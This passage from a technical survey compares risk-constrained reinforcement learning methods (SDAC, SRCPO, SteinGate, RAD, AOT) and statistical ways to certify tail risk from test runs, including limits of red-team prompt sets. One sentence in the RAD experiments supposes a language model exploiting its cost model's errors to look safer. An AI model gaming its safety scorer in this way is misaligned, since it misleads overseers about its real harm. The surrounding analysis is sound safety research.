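A one-step target inherits the critic's errors. A target made of all the actual costs in an episode avoids this, but varies more between episodes. SDAC mixes one-step, two-step and longer targets, with weights proportional to 1, λ, λ² and so on. It builds the mixture backwards through a recorded run. At each step it adds the current cost to the target from the following step, mixes in the one-step target, sorts the values and keeps a fixed number of quantiles. Raising λ reduced violations on a navigation task, but also reduced reward.

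For each kind of cost, SDAC limits:

mean + k × standard deviation

With k = 1.27, this measure equals the average of the worst 25% of costs if costs follow a normal distribution. With other distributions, it can give a better policy a worse score. A policy with a constant cost of 10 scores 10. A policy that costs 10 on 90% of runs and nothing on the rest scores 9 + 1.27 × 3 = 12.8, although it never costs more than the first policy. Kim, Lee and Oh acknowledge that the measure is not coherent and that it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk.

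SDAC looks for the best policy within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy where SDAC's estimates should stay accurate. If no policy there meets every limit, it takes the smallest step that should reduce every cost that is over its limit without breaking the other limits. Other methods usually repair one constraint at a time. The proof that SDAC's steps eventually satisfy every limit assumes that the constraints are convex, which is generally not true with neural networks.

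On three simulated legged robots, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method to satisfy limits on the mean costs for balance, body height and footstep timing. On four Safety Gym tasks, where k = 1.27 and the limit covered more than the mean, it had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method.

### A spectral limit with a convergence guarantee

Kim and colleagues replaced the mean and standard deviation with a spectral risk measure for each cost. Their algorithm, SRCPO, first approximates the measure's weight function by a staircase with M heights, η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M. The risk is then the minimum, over a set of thresholds β, of E[g(C)] plus a term that does not depend on the policy, where

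g(x) = η₁x + Σ (ηⱼ₊₁ − ηⱼ)(x − βⱼ)+

This extends Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, which has a single threshold. Once the thresholds are fixed, the constraint is a limit on expected disutility, and the algorithm can handle it by adding accumulated cost to the state. SRCPO repeats two steps:

1. For each candidate set of thresholds, improve a policy. If the policy meets its limits, the update mainly raises reward; otherwise, it mainly lowers the violated costs.
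2. Make candidates more likely if their policies earn a high reward without breaking the limits.

Kim and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy if there are finitely many states, actions and candidate thresholds, and some policy stays strictly within the limits. They describe this as the first such guarantee for this problem, since earlier methods were guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

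The guarantee does not cover their experiments, which used neural networks on continuous tasks. They also removed accumulated cost from the networks' inputs to make the comparison with other algorithms fair. The staircase adds an error of at most the largest possible cost times the largest weight, divided by M. This bound gives no assurance when the weights grow without limit towards the worst outcome, although such weights offer the most protection against rare disasters.

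In tests on four navigation tasks and two legged robots, with limits on the average of the worst 25% of costs, SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limits. Another test compared three weightings at similar average cost, using 500 episodes from each trained policy. CVaR had the widest gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile, probably because the other two weightings put increasing weight on higher costs within the tail.

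SRCPO accepts several constraints, so a designer could approximate second-order dominance by entering the same cost many times with different weightings. Kim and colleagues used the extra constraints only for different kinds of cost. A newer method, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), learns the cost distribution with an implicit quantile network but limits only one CVaR.

### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (July 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer chooses in advance. This avoids estimating the tail.

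The method divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. With a limit of 25, costs of 25, 30 and 3,000 all become 1. The reference specifies an acceptable share of episodes at 0, an acceptable share at 1 and a smooth curve in between. The default curve is the Beta(2, 5) distribution, whose density is proportional to x(1 − x)⁴. Its mean is 2/7, or a cost of about 7 when the limit is 25.

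After each batch of episodes, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Measure any shortfall in the share of episodes at 0 and any excess in the share at 1.
2. Measure how far the costs in between depart from the reference curve.
3. Multiply these differences by fixed weights and add them to the reference's own risk, which is its average value of a function h that rises from 0 to 1 with cost. Call the total U.
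4. If U is at most a budget ε, update the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, ignore reward and update it to reduce cost.

Step 2 uses the kernelised Stein discrepancy. If costs x follow a density p, and s(x) is the slope of ln p(x), then the average of

f′(x) + f(x)s(x)

is zero for every suitable smooth function f. For the default reference, s(x) = 1/x − 4/(1 − x). Choosing f(x) = x(1 − x) turns the expression into 2 − 7x, which averages zero only if the mean cost is 2/7. Other choices of f test other features of the curve, and the discrepancy measures the largest departure from zero over a whole family of functions. The calculation needs only the sampled costs and s(x), so nobody has to estimate the policy's cost density.

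The comparison is two-sided, so a policy with unusually low costs also counts as departing from the reference. To handle this, the implementation replaces U with the batch's own average of h when almost no episodes reach the limit and that average is no higher than the reference's.

The main experiments used four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, ten million steps of training and six random seeds. SteinGate was compared with four baselines:

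- CPO limits the mean cost, and also supplies SteinGate's policy updates.
- EVO fits an extreme-value model to the tail.
- Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state.
- Simmer does the same and also changes the budget during training.

Each cell gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward in those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarGoal | CarCircle |
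|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%; 19.2 | 77.5%; 47.2 | 25.7%; 22.9 | 57.8%; 18.2 |
| EVO | 98.8%; 3.7 | 99.0%; 44.3 | 99.7%; 3.2 | 99.5%; 15.6 |
| Sauté | 56.3%; 14.3 | 99.2%; 41.3 | 57.5%; 17.5 | 99.8%; 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8%; 12.3 | 91.5%; 40.8 | 69.8%; 15.6 | 97.7%; 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%; 9.8 | 99.2%; 46.2 | 99.8%; 12.7 | 99.7%; 16.8 |

SteinGate was as safe as EVO and collected about three to four times as much reward on the two goal tasks. It also kept costs low on four locomotion tasks with speed limits. When the navigation cost limit was tightened from 25 to 10, its costs hovered around the new limit. A stricter reference, Beta(1, 10), left costs much the same but lowered reward.

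The comparison has some weaknesses. EVO's public code left several settings unspecified, so the experimenters chose them after a limited search. They did not report CPO with a lower budget, although Tetteh and Fleming found that lowering the budget on mean cost can be enough on some tasks. SteinGate's reference has a mean cost of 7 against a limit of 25, so part of SteinGate's advantage may come from its lower target cost. The table shows how often episodes exceed the limit, but not by how much.

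The default settings also make it unclear how much the Stein comparison contributes. Under the Beta(2, 5) reference, about 11% of costs are above half the limit. If h is a smooth step at half the limit, as the listed parameters suggest, the reference's risk is about 0.11. The budget ε is 0.10, so U would always be too high, and the policy could pursue reward only through the shortcut. For a batch of 16 episodes, the shortcut would require roughly that no episode reach the limit and at most one exceed half of it. That rule might account for much of the result.

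### What each method limits

| Method | What it estimates | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO, Zhang and Weng | Quantiles of each cost | One number per cost |
| Martin and colleagues | Distribution of return for each action | Nothing |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Ranking of episode rewards | One number: mean cost |
| SDAC, Kim, Lee and Oh | Quantiles of each cost | One number per cost: mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation |
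| SRCPO, Kim and colleagues | Quantiles of each cost | One number per cost: a spectral measure |
| *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* | Quantiles of cost | One number: CVaR |
| *SteinGate* | Sampled costs, capped at the limit | One number: reference risk plus distance from a reference curve |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Quantiles of cost | The curve, by comparison with a benchmark |

SDPO, SDAC and SRCPO can enforce several limits at once, but in their experiments each limit applied to a different kind of cost. A robot with three limits, for example, might have only one on collisions.

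SteinGate comes closer to limiting the curve, but it adds all the differences into one total. With the default weights, reducing the discrepancy in the middle by 0.1 offsets one more episode in a hundred going over the limit. A limit line or a dominance constraint would not allow that trade-off. Of the methods in the table, only the one by Chittepu and colleagues, which fine-tunes language models, builds its constraint from first-order dominance.

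### Why training breaks the limits

**Few samples in the tail.** On the goal tasks, each SteinGate update uses 16 episodes. An accident that happens once in 100 episodes is missing from 85% of such batches. SteinGate's error bound for U is also loose with so few episodes. At 95% confidence and with a weight of 1, uncertainty about the shares at 0 and 1 alone adds 0.77 to the bound, while the budget is 0.10. Reducing that 0.77 to 0.10 would take about 960 episodes per update. In tests, SteinGate kept average costs under the limit with as few as eight episodes per update, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about rare accidents.

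**Biased estimates.** A distributional critic learns partly from its own predictions, so if it underestimates rare harm in one state, the error spreads to the states that lead there. A cost function learned from human judgements can also be biased. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found that the true costs on a navigation task had a long-tailed distribution, but a standard model of human preferences produced a roughly symmetric one. A critic trained on those learned costs would miss the tail even if it estimated their distribution perfectly.

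**Oscillating multipliers.** Many constrained methods adjust a Lagrange multiplier λ after each batch:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)

The delivery robot's limit allows a total harm of 10 in at most 10% of runs. The best policy for the current multiplier reaches 10 in 25% of runs when the multiplier is below 2 and never when it is above 2. If the robot switches fully to the best policy after each update, the multiplier rises by 0.15 times the step size when the policy breaks the limit and falls by 0.10 times the step size when it does not. The robot therefore uses the policy that breaks the limit for 40% of updates. Its average risk over training is exactly 10%, but each policy's risk is either 25% or zero, and the final policy may be the one that breaks the limit.

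Kim, Lee and Oh found that WCSAC, a multiplier-based method, failed to keep legged robots within the limits, which they attribute to the multiplier and policy changing at the same time. SDPO's barrier has no multiplier, but its logarithm is undefined once the estimated risk reaches the limit. SteinGate's switch responds to the latest batch instead of accumulating past violations. If measurements were accurate and policy changes were small, such a switch would keep the delivery robot close to its 10% limit, exceeding it by about as much as one update changes the risk. But with 16 episodes per batch, the measurements would often be wrong.

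## Training language models under a dominance constraint

Chittepu and colleagues call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. It keeps most of Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between two cost distributions.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give replies that people prefer. A single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict because refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank each pair of replies to a prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

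A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It is trained so that σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), estimates the probability that an annotator finds reply y more helpful than reply y′. A cost model C learns harmfulness in the same way, with an extra loss term that pushes the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe replies below zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted the cost of every reply to be at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

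maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ −d

The designer chooses d, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty on cost during training.

Because safe replies have negative costs, Markov's inequality no longer limits the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that very safe replies can offset harmful ones. With d = 10, a model could score −20 on 99 replies out of 100 and 970 on the other, for an average of −10.1.

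The difference between two scores is also a poor measure of how much more harm one reply does than the other. If one reply scores 3 higher, the model predicts only that annotators will find it more harmful about 95% of the time. First-order dominance suits such scores because its result stays the same if we stretch or compress the scale without changing the order of the scores, whereas comparisons of averages or CVaR can change.

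### The constraint

RAD's benchmark is the reference model, which has learned to imitate example replies but has had no reinforcement learning. Both cost distributions pool the replies to all prompts. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) be the cost quantiles of the reference model and the model in training. The gaps between them add up to two totals:

- Improvements: I = ∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))+ dq
- Setbacks: S = ∫ (Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q))+ dq

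The new model dominates the reference exactly when S = 0. RAD, however, constrains I:

maximise E[R] − β × KL subject to I ≥ κ

KL divergence measures how far the new model's replies have drifted from the reference model's. Penalising it makes the new model less likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Optimal transport

Chittepu and colleagues calculate I by treating it as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving a unit of probability from x to y is (y − x)+, where x is a cost under the new model and y is a cost under the reference model.

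Suppose three replies from the new model have harm scores of 1, 6 and 7, and three from the reference model have scores of 2, 5 and 9. Give each pair a value equal to the amount by which the reference score exceeds the new one, or 0 if it doesn't. Pairing the scores in order of size gives values of 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1. Pairing 1 with 9, 6 with 2 and 7 with 5 gives 8, 0 and 0, an average of 2.7. For any convex function of the difference, pairing in order of size gives the lowest average, which equals I.

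The cheapest pairing can change abruptly when the costs move slightly, which makes it awkward to differentiate. RAD therefore lets each cost split its probability among several partners. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ, RAD minimises

Σ Pᵢⱼ (yⱼ − xᵢ)+ + χ Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The second term is lowest when the probability is evenly spread, so the solution is unique and changes smoothly. Sinkhorn iteration finds this solution by starting with a table of the values exp(−price/χ) and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both have the right totals. The experiments used χ = 0.01. As χ approaches zero, the result approaches I.

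### What the model learns from each reply

The algorithm then needs to know how a change in the model's parameters would affect I. It multiplies the effect of each quantile on I by the effect of the parameters on that quantile. The exact formula for the second effect is −∇F(q)/f(q), where ∇F(q) shows how the probability of a cost of at most q responds to the parameters, and f(q) is the density of costs at q. The density is unknown, so RAD leaves it out. The result is a bonus that the algorithm adds to the reward of each reply y:

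bonus = λ × Σ gᵢ × 1[C(y) ≤ qᵢ]

The qᵢ are the new model's estimated quantiles, gᵢ is how much I rises per unit decrease in qᵢ, and the bracket equals 1 if the reply's cost is at most qᵢ and 0 otherwise. The multiplier λ rises while I is below κ and falls when I is above it. The algorithm makes replies more likely when the sum of their reward and bonus is high.

For example, suppose RAD uses five quantiles:

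| Level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| New model | −30 | −20 | −12 | 2 | 40 |
| Reference minus new | 20 | 15 | 12 | 3 | −10 |

The improvements total 50, so I = 50/5 = 10. Ignoring the smoothing, gᵢ is 1/5 for the first four quantiles and 0 for the last, because slightly lowering the last quantile's value of 40 would not change I. A reply with a cost of −25 gets a bonus of 0.6λ, since three improved quantiles are above it. Replies with costs of 10 and 400 get no bonus.

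The bonus therefore does not favour a cost of 10 over a cost of 400. It does favour low-cost replies over both, so training may still make severe harm rarer. Because the bonus depends on a reply's rank rather than the size of its cost, a few wildly wrong scores from the cost model have little effect. But omitting the density also reduces the tail's influence. Costs are sparse there, so dividing by the density would have given the highest quantiles more weight.

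### What the constraint guarantees

A lower limit on I does not limit S. The following example is this report's own, not Chittepu and colleagues'. Suppose the reference model's replies have a cost of 20 with probability 0.99 and 100 otherwise, while the new model's have a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 otherwise. Improvements total 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the new model satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. Yet the worst 1% of its replies have ten times the cost of the reference model's worst 1%.

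The constraint does not control the mean cost either. The mean falls by I − S. Here S = 0.01 × 900 = 9, so the mean falls by 19.8 − 9 = 10.8, from 20.8 to 10. If the worst replies cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the value of I would still be 19.8, but the mean would rise from 20.8 to 100.

Since I is never less than I − S, any model that lowers the mean cost by κ also satisfies RAD's constraint. The constraint is therefore looser than the matching limit on expected cost.

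Chittepu and colleagues guarantee that the mean cost falls by at least κ if the reverse gaps vanish (S = 0). They say that S typically approaches zero as training converges. However, they report I − S rather than S in their dominance comparisons, so these results do not show whether any model dominated the reference.

A designer could narrow the gap by adding a second constraint, S ≤ ε, for a small ε. The Slater condition requires ε to be positive, so the constraint would still permit very rare, very large harms, but this allowance would be explicit.

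### Weighting the tail

RAD can weight some quantiles more than others by multiplying the gap at each quantile q by w(q) before adding the gaps up. The CVaR version, for instance, puts a weight of 10 on the worst 10% of replies. The weighted improvements minus the weighted setbacks equal the fall in the spectral risk measure with weights w. If the weighted setbacks are zero, the constraint guarantees that this measure falls by at least κ.

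Tail weights stop improvements in ordinary replies from counting towards κ. Suppose the reference model again costs 20 with probability 0.99 and 100 otherwise. The table gives the weighted improvements for three possible new models:

| New model | Equal weights | Worst 10% only | Worst 1% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with probability 0.90, otherwise 1,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 with probability 0.99, otherwise 1,000 | 19.8 | 18 | 0 |
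| 0 with probability 0.999, otherwise 1,000,000 | 20.7 | 27 | 90 |

With κ = 10, equal weights accept all three models. Weighting the worst 10% excludes the first, and weighting the worst 1% also excludes the second. All three weightings accept the third, although its mean cost is 1,000. Concentrating the weights on an even smaller share of the worst outcomes would still accept models whose severe harms are rare enough.

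Weights also cannot help with harms that never appear in the training samples. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would trigger it about a hundred times. They tested a method that extrapolates from the riskiest test prompts, and it underestimated the highest risk in deployment for all eleven language models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses part of the problem by sampling bad replies more often during training, so that the model gets more updates from rare failures.

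### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on the Alpaca instruction dataset to get the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a set of human judgements of helpfulness and harm. For Safe RLHF, they limited the mean cost to −10, which matched RAD's κ of 10 because the reference model's mean cost was about zero.

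The researchers trained seven versions of RAD with different weights, three times each. The cost model classified replies to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models gave the less harmful reply. The table shows the average share of safe replies on BeaverTails, with the standard deviation across the three runs, and the HarmBench results against Safe RLHF. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

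| Model | Safe replies | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, CVaR (worst 10%) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights (3q²) | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, linear weights (2q) | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
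| RAD, 90% quantile | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 ± 0.00 | – | – |
| Reference model | 0.55 ± 0.00 | – | – |

Five versions of RAD gave a higher share of safe replies than Safe RLHF, and two gave a lower share. The cost model used to score these replies was also used in training, so a language model that learned to exploit the cost model's errors would look safer than it was.

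HarmBench avoids this problem by using a different judge. Every version of RAD beat the reference model there, winning 67% to 77% of comparisons. Against Safe RLHF, the versions with equal weights and Wang weights lost slightly more often than they won. The other five won more often than they lost, but the CVaR version's lead of 3.7 percentage points was smaller than the variation between runs. The version with power weights had the clearest lead, 9.7 points, with standard deviations of 2.0 points for wins and 2.7 for losses.

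At the setting used, the paper's formula for the Wang weights gives weights that average about 2.9 instead of 1. If the code used the same formula, κ = 10 required only about a third as much improvement from the Wang version.

Neither test measures how severe the worst replies were. The share of safe replies is one point on the cost distribution, and a pairwise judgement records which reply is worse but not by how much. A third comparison measures severity using costs from the cost model. On average, the CVaR version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the worst 10% of replies but a higher mean cost, as expected from its weights. The linear-weight version and the 90%-quantile version did slightly worse than Safe RLHF even on their own target measures, though by less than the variation between runs.

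The reward model scored Safe RLHF's replies higher than those of the CVaR, quantile and linear versions. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

It is hard to know how much of RAD's advantage comes from its constraint, because the Safe RLHF runs used a different training algorithm, which needs a separate critic network and twice as many GPUs. The version of RAD with equal weights uses RAD's algorithm without emphasizing the tail, and it did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. The tail weights therefore probably account for most of the gains. Those weights could just as well be used in a direct limit on a spectral risk measure, which would also count setbacks.

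### Dominance over rewards

An earlier method, AOT, does penalise setbacks. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) use it to train a model on replies that people preferred or rejected. Each reply's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. AOT is designed to make the scores of preferred replies higher than those of rejected replies at every quantile.

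AOT sorts both sets of scores, pairs them by rank and minimises the average of a penalty h on the differences:

(1/n) × Σ h(uᵢ − vᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th lowest score among the preferred replies and vᵢ the i-th lowest among the rejected ones. One choice of h is the squared shortfall, which is zero when uᵢ is at least vᵢ. If we applied this penalty to the costs in the five-quantile example above, the four improvements would add nothing and the setback at the top would add 10²/5 = 20. RAD instead counts the improvements and ignores the setback.

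Melnyk and colleagues prove that the violation of the dominance constraint caused by limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Larger batches also gave better results in their experiments. Their method raised Merlinite-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 17.1% to 31.3%, while the best of three standard methods reached 27.7%.

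These results provide little evidence about safety. AOT compares how likely the model is to produce replies already in a dataset, so it does not constrain the harm in the replies the model later writes. Melnyk and colleagues say that AOT is not enough to make a deployed model safe. AOT's penalty could be combined with RAD's cost distributions, which come from the model's own replies.

### Later methods

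Limits on expected cost remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats Safe RLHF's expected-cost limit as the standard objective. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, later in 2026), which shares three authors with RAD, also limits expected cost. It leaves the model unchanged and selects among several of its replies by the score R − λC. Expected cost falls as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the right λ. Second-order dominance would need a separate multiplier for each cost level, but each constraint would still limit an average, so a similar search might work.

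Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the desired risk level as an input, so a medical service could use a more cautious setting than a creative-writing tool. Changing some of the model's parameters according to the risk level gave more reliable control than stating the level in the prompt. Their measure averages the reward of the worst replies to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. Like SDPO's averaging over starting states, this can understate harm concentrated in a few prompts. RAD's pooled distribution avoids this, but replies to adversarial prompts may fill its tail and hide rare failures on ordinary prompts. To guard against both problems, a service would need to limit both the per-prompt and the pooled distributions.

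*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a spectral limit at run time to language models that act in several steps, such as reading files and calling tools. Before each action, the system samples possible outcomes and compares the spectral risk of the next step's cost with what remains of a shared budget. With Llama3-70B, this cut the success rate of attacks through the user's prompt from 88% to 44%, without reducing performance when there was no attack.

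However, the budget does not limit the risk of the whole task. Suppose the budget is 10 and every step has a 1% chance of costing 50. The average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes for one step is 5, so the system allows the step. If nothing goes wrong, the full budget is still available and the system allows the next step too. Over 20 steps, the chance of an accident reaches 18%, and the average cost of the worst 10% of tasks is 50, five times the budget.

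## Certifying a risk profile from data

A policy trained under a limit may still exceed it. To check, an operator can freeze the policy, run it many times in the conditions it will face, and record the harm from each run. The fraction of runs with harm of at most x, F̂(x), estimates the true distribution function F(x). A finite sample can make a policy look safer than it is, so a certificate also needs a margin for error.

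### One band for every measure

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a single margin ε that holds at every cost level at once. For n independent runs,

P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for at least one x) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40/(2n)), which is 0.043 for 1,000 runs. The whole true curve then lies within 0.043 of F̂ with 95% confidence, whatever the curve's shape. Adding 0.043 to the sample's exceedance curve gives an upper limit on the true one.

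Raising the exceedance curve never lowers a quantile, CVaR or spectral measure, so computing any of them from the band's upper curve gives an upper limit on its true value. All these limits hold together whenever the band contains the true curve, so the 5% error allowance does not have to be divided among them (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*). An operator can therefore look at the data before choosing a measure, and a regulator who prefers another one can compute it from the same runs.

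Suppose policy A, which has a 10% chance of a cost of 10, runs 1,000 times and has exactly 100 accidents. Some of the limits depend on the largest cost a run could possibly have:

| Measure | In the sample | Upper limit if costs cannot exceed 100 | Upper limit if costs cannot exceed 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cost of 10 or more | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 10 | 10 |
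| 99% quantile | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mean | 1 | 5.3 | about 430 |
| Spectral measure with weights 2p | 1.9 | 10.2 | about 840 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 10 | 87 | about 8,600 |

Under the band, up to 4.3% of runs could have a higher cost than any run in the sample. An upper bound on an average that includes the tail must count all of those runs at the maximum possible cost, so if there is no maximum, the bound is infinite. In one of Budde and colleagues' tests, 100 simulations of a coupon-collecting process had a mean of 13.1, with a confidence interval from 10.1 to infinity. With 1,000 simulations, the lower end rose to 11.8 but the upper end was still infinite. Their method can bound CVaR without a maximum, but only because their CVaR averages the lowest outcomes. For costs, the maximum has to come from outside the data, such as from a robot's top speed and heaviest load.

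### How many clean runs a rare harm requires

With 1,000 runs, the DKW upper limit on the exceedance curve is at least 0.043 at every level below the maximum cost. It therefore cannot certify that at most 1% of runs exceed a given level below the maximum, even if every test run was harmless.

For a single level of harm chosen in advance, counting accidents works much better. If each run causes an accident with probability p, the chance of no accidents in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if 1,000 runs produce no accidents, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.003.

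| Limit to certify | Clean runs needed by counting | Clean runs needed with the DKW band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 18,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 184 million |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test language models. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, and a 59% chance on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. Even the largest of the eight test sets, with 2,100 prompts, can lower the upper limit only to 0.14%.

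A test that permits no accidents also rejects many good policies. If the limit is 1 accident in 10,000 runs, a policy with a rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as safe as required, but it would complete 30,000 runs without an accident only 22% of the time. Allowing one accident makes the test easier to pass, but raises the number of runs needed to about 47,400.

Limits from industrial safety are far stricter. For a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a year, the British criterion, extended to accidents with 100 deaths, allows one such accident in 100 million runs. Certifying this would take 300 million clean runs, or 30,000 years of operation. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs.

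Testers need fewer runs if they know something about how failures happen. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses logical analysis to prove that a program is correct except on a small set of inputs, and then tests only those. If one input in a million falls in that set, the program meets the one-in-a-billion target as long as it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 of them. About 3,000 clean runs on inputs from the set can certify that rate.

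Another approach, multilevel splitting, multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. If at most 1% of runs lead to a near miss and at most 1% of near misses lead to an accident, the accident rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The tester must be able to start runs from near misses that are typical of real use, which usually requires a simulator. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies this kind of test to AI agents that act in several steps. It also notes that if a system fails only when all its components fail, testing the components separately does not reduce the amount of testing needed unless the tester can assume something about how their failures are related.

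### Bands that narrow in the tail

Counting handles only one level at a time, while the DKW band covers all levels at once but is wider than necessary at the extremes. A better band uses the sorted costs, or order statistics. If costs have a continuous distribution, the value of F at the i-th lowest of n costs follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, whatever the shape of F. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of this value is about 0.016 in the middle of the sample but only 0.001 at the highest cost, so the band can be much narrower at the ends than in the middle.

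A Berk–Jones band gives each order statistic the same small chance of error, set so that all the limits hold together with 95% confidence. Even dividing the 5% equally among 1,000 order statistics would limit the chance of exceeding the highest cost in the sample to 0.99%, compared with 4.3% for the DKW band. The Berk–Jones limit is lower still, because it accounts for the tendency of errors at neighbouring order statistics to occur together. A thousand harmless runs can thus certify a 1% limit without anyone choosing the cost level in advance. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes a related band whose width at the extremes shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, instead of 1/√n.

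*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) turned such bands into a general method for certifying machine-learning predictors. The method computes any weighted average of quantiles from the band. To choose among m predictors using the same data, it divides the error allowance by m so that all m bands hold simultaneously. If only the tail matters, it can drop the lower order statistics and use the whole allowance for the rest.

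The method was tested on MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model has to list the objects it sees, with losses between 0 and 1. For CVaR, a fixed-width band gave an upper limit of 0.97, which is almost useless. The Berk–Jones band gave 0.45 and the version focused on the tail gave 0.42, while the actual value was about 0.21. Because the Berk–Jones band covers every measure, its limit on the mean was looser, at 0.088, than the 0.055 from a method designed only for the mean. The actual mean was 0.048.

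The operator can use these bands to certify a limit line only if the line stays above roughly 3/n up to the maximum possible cost. Dominance over a benchmark is harder to certify because, above the highest cost in the benchmark's record, there is no evidence that the benchmark ever causes such harm, while the upper limit for the new policy is still above zero. Without further assumptions, the operator cannot certify first-order dominance at every level from any finite sample unless the benchmark's record includes the maximum possible cost. The operator can certify it up to a chosen level, or with a small slack.

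### Occupancy-based quantile risk control

An operator who needs only one measure can get a tighter limit. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies where the next m losses will fall among n recorded losses. When sorted, the recorded losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If all the losses are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, every possible combination of bin counts for the m future losses is equally likely.

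With two recorded losses and two future ones, for example, there are three bins and six ways to fill them. Each has a probability of 1/6, including the one in which both future losses are worse than anything recorded. The method uses this fact as follows:

1. List the ways to fill the bins, or draw a large random selection if there are too many.
2. For each one, raise every future loss to the top of its bin. The top of the last bin is the maximum possible loss.
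3. Compute the chosen risk measure each time.
4. For 90% confidence, report the value that 90% of the results do not exceed.

Shi and colleagues used 200 recorded losses to adjust how many labels a model attaches to each input, then tested the result on 500 new cases. Longer lists miss fewer objects but tell the user less, so the best setting keeps the risk just under the limit, which was 0.4 with 90% confidence. On MS COCO, they measured risk as the average of the loss quantiles from 85% to 95%. The gap between actual and permitted risk was 0.066 with their new method and 0.309 with the best Berk–Jones method, and the average list shrank from 5.1 labels to 3.1. The new method met the limit in 90.4% of 1,000 trials. The Berk–Jones method met it every time, which suggests it was too cautious. CDRC-L, whose guarantee holds only for large samples, was tested on CVaR and met the limit in only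 84% of trials.

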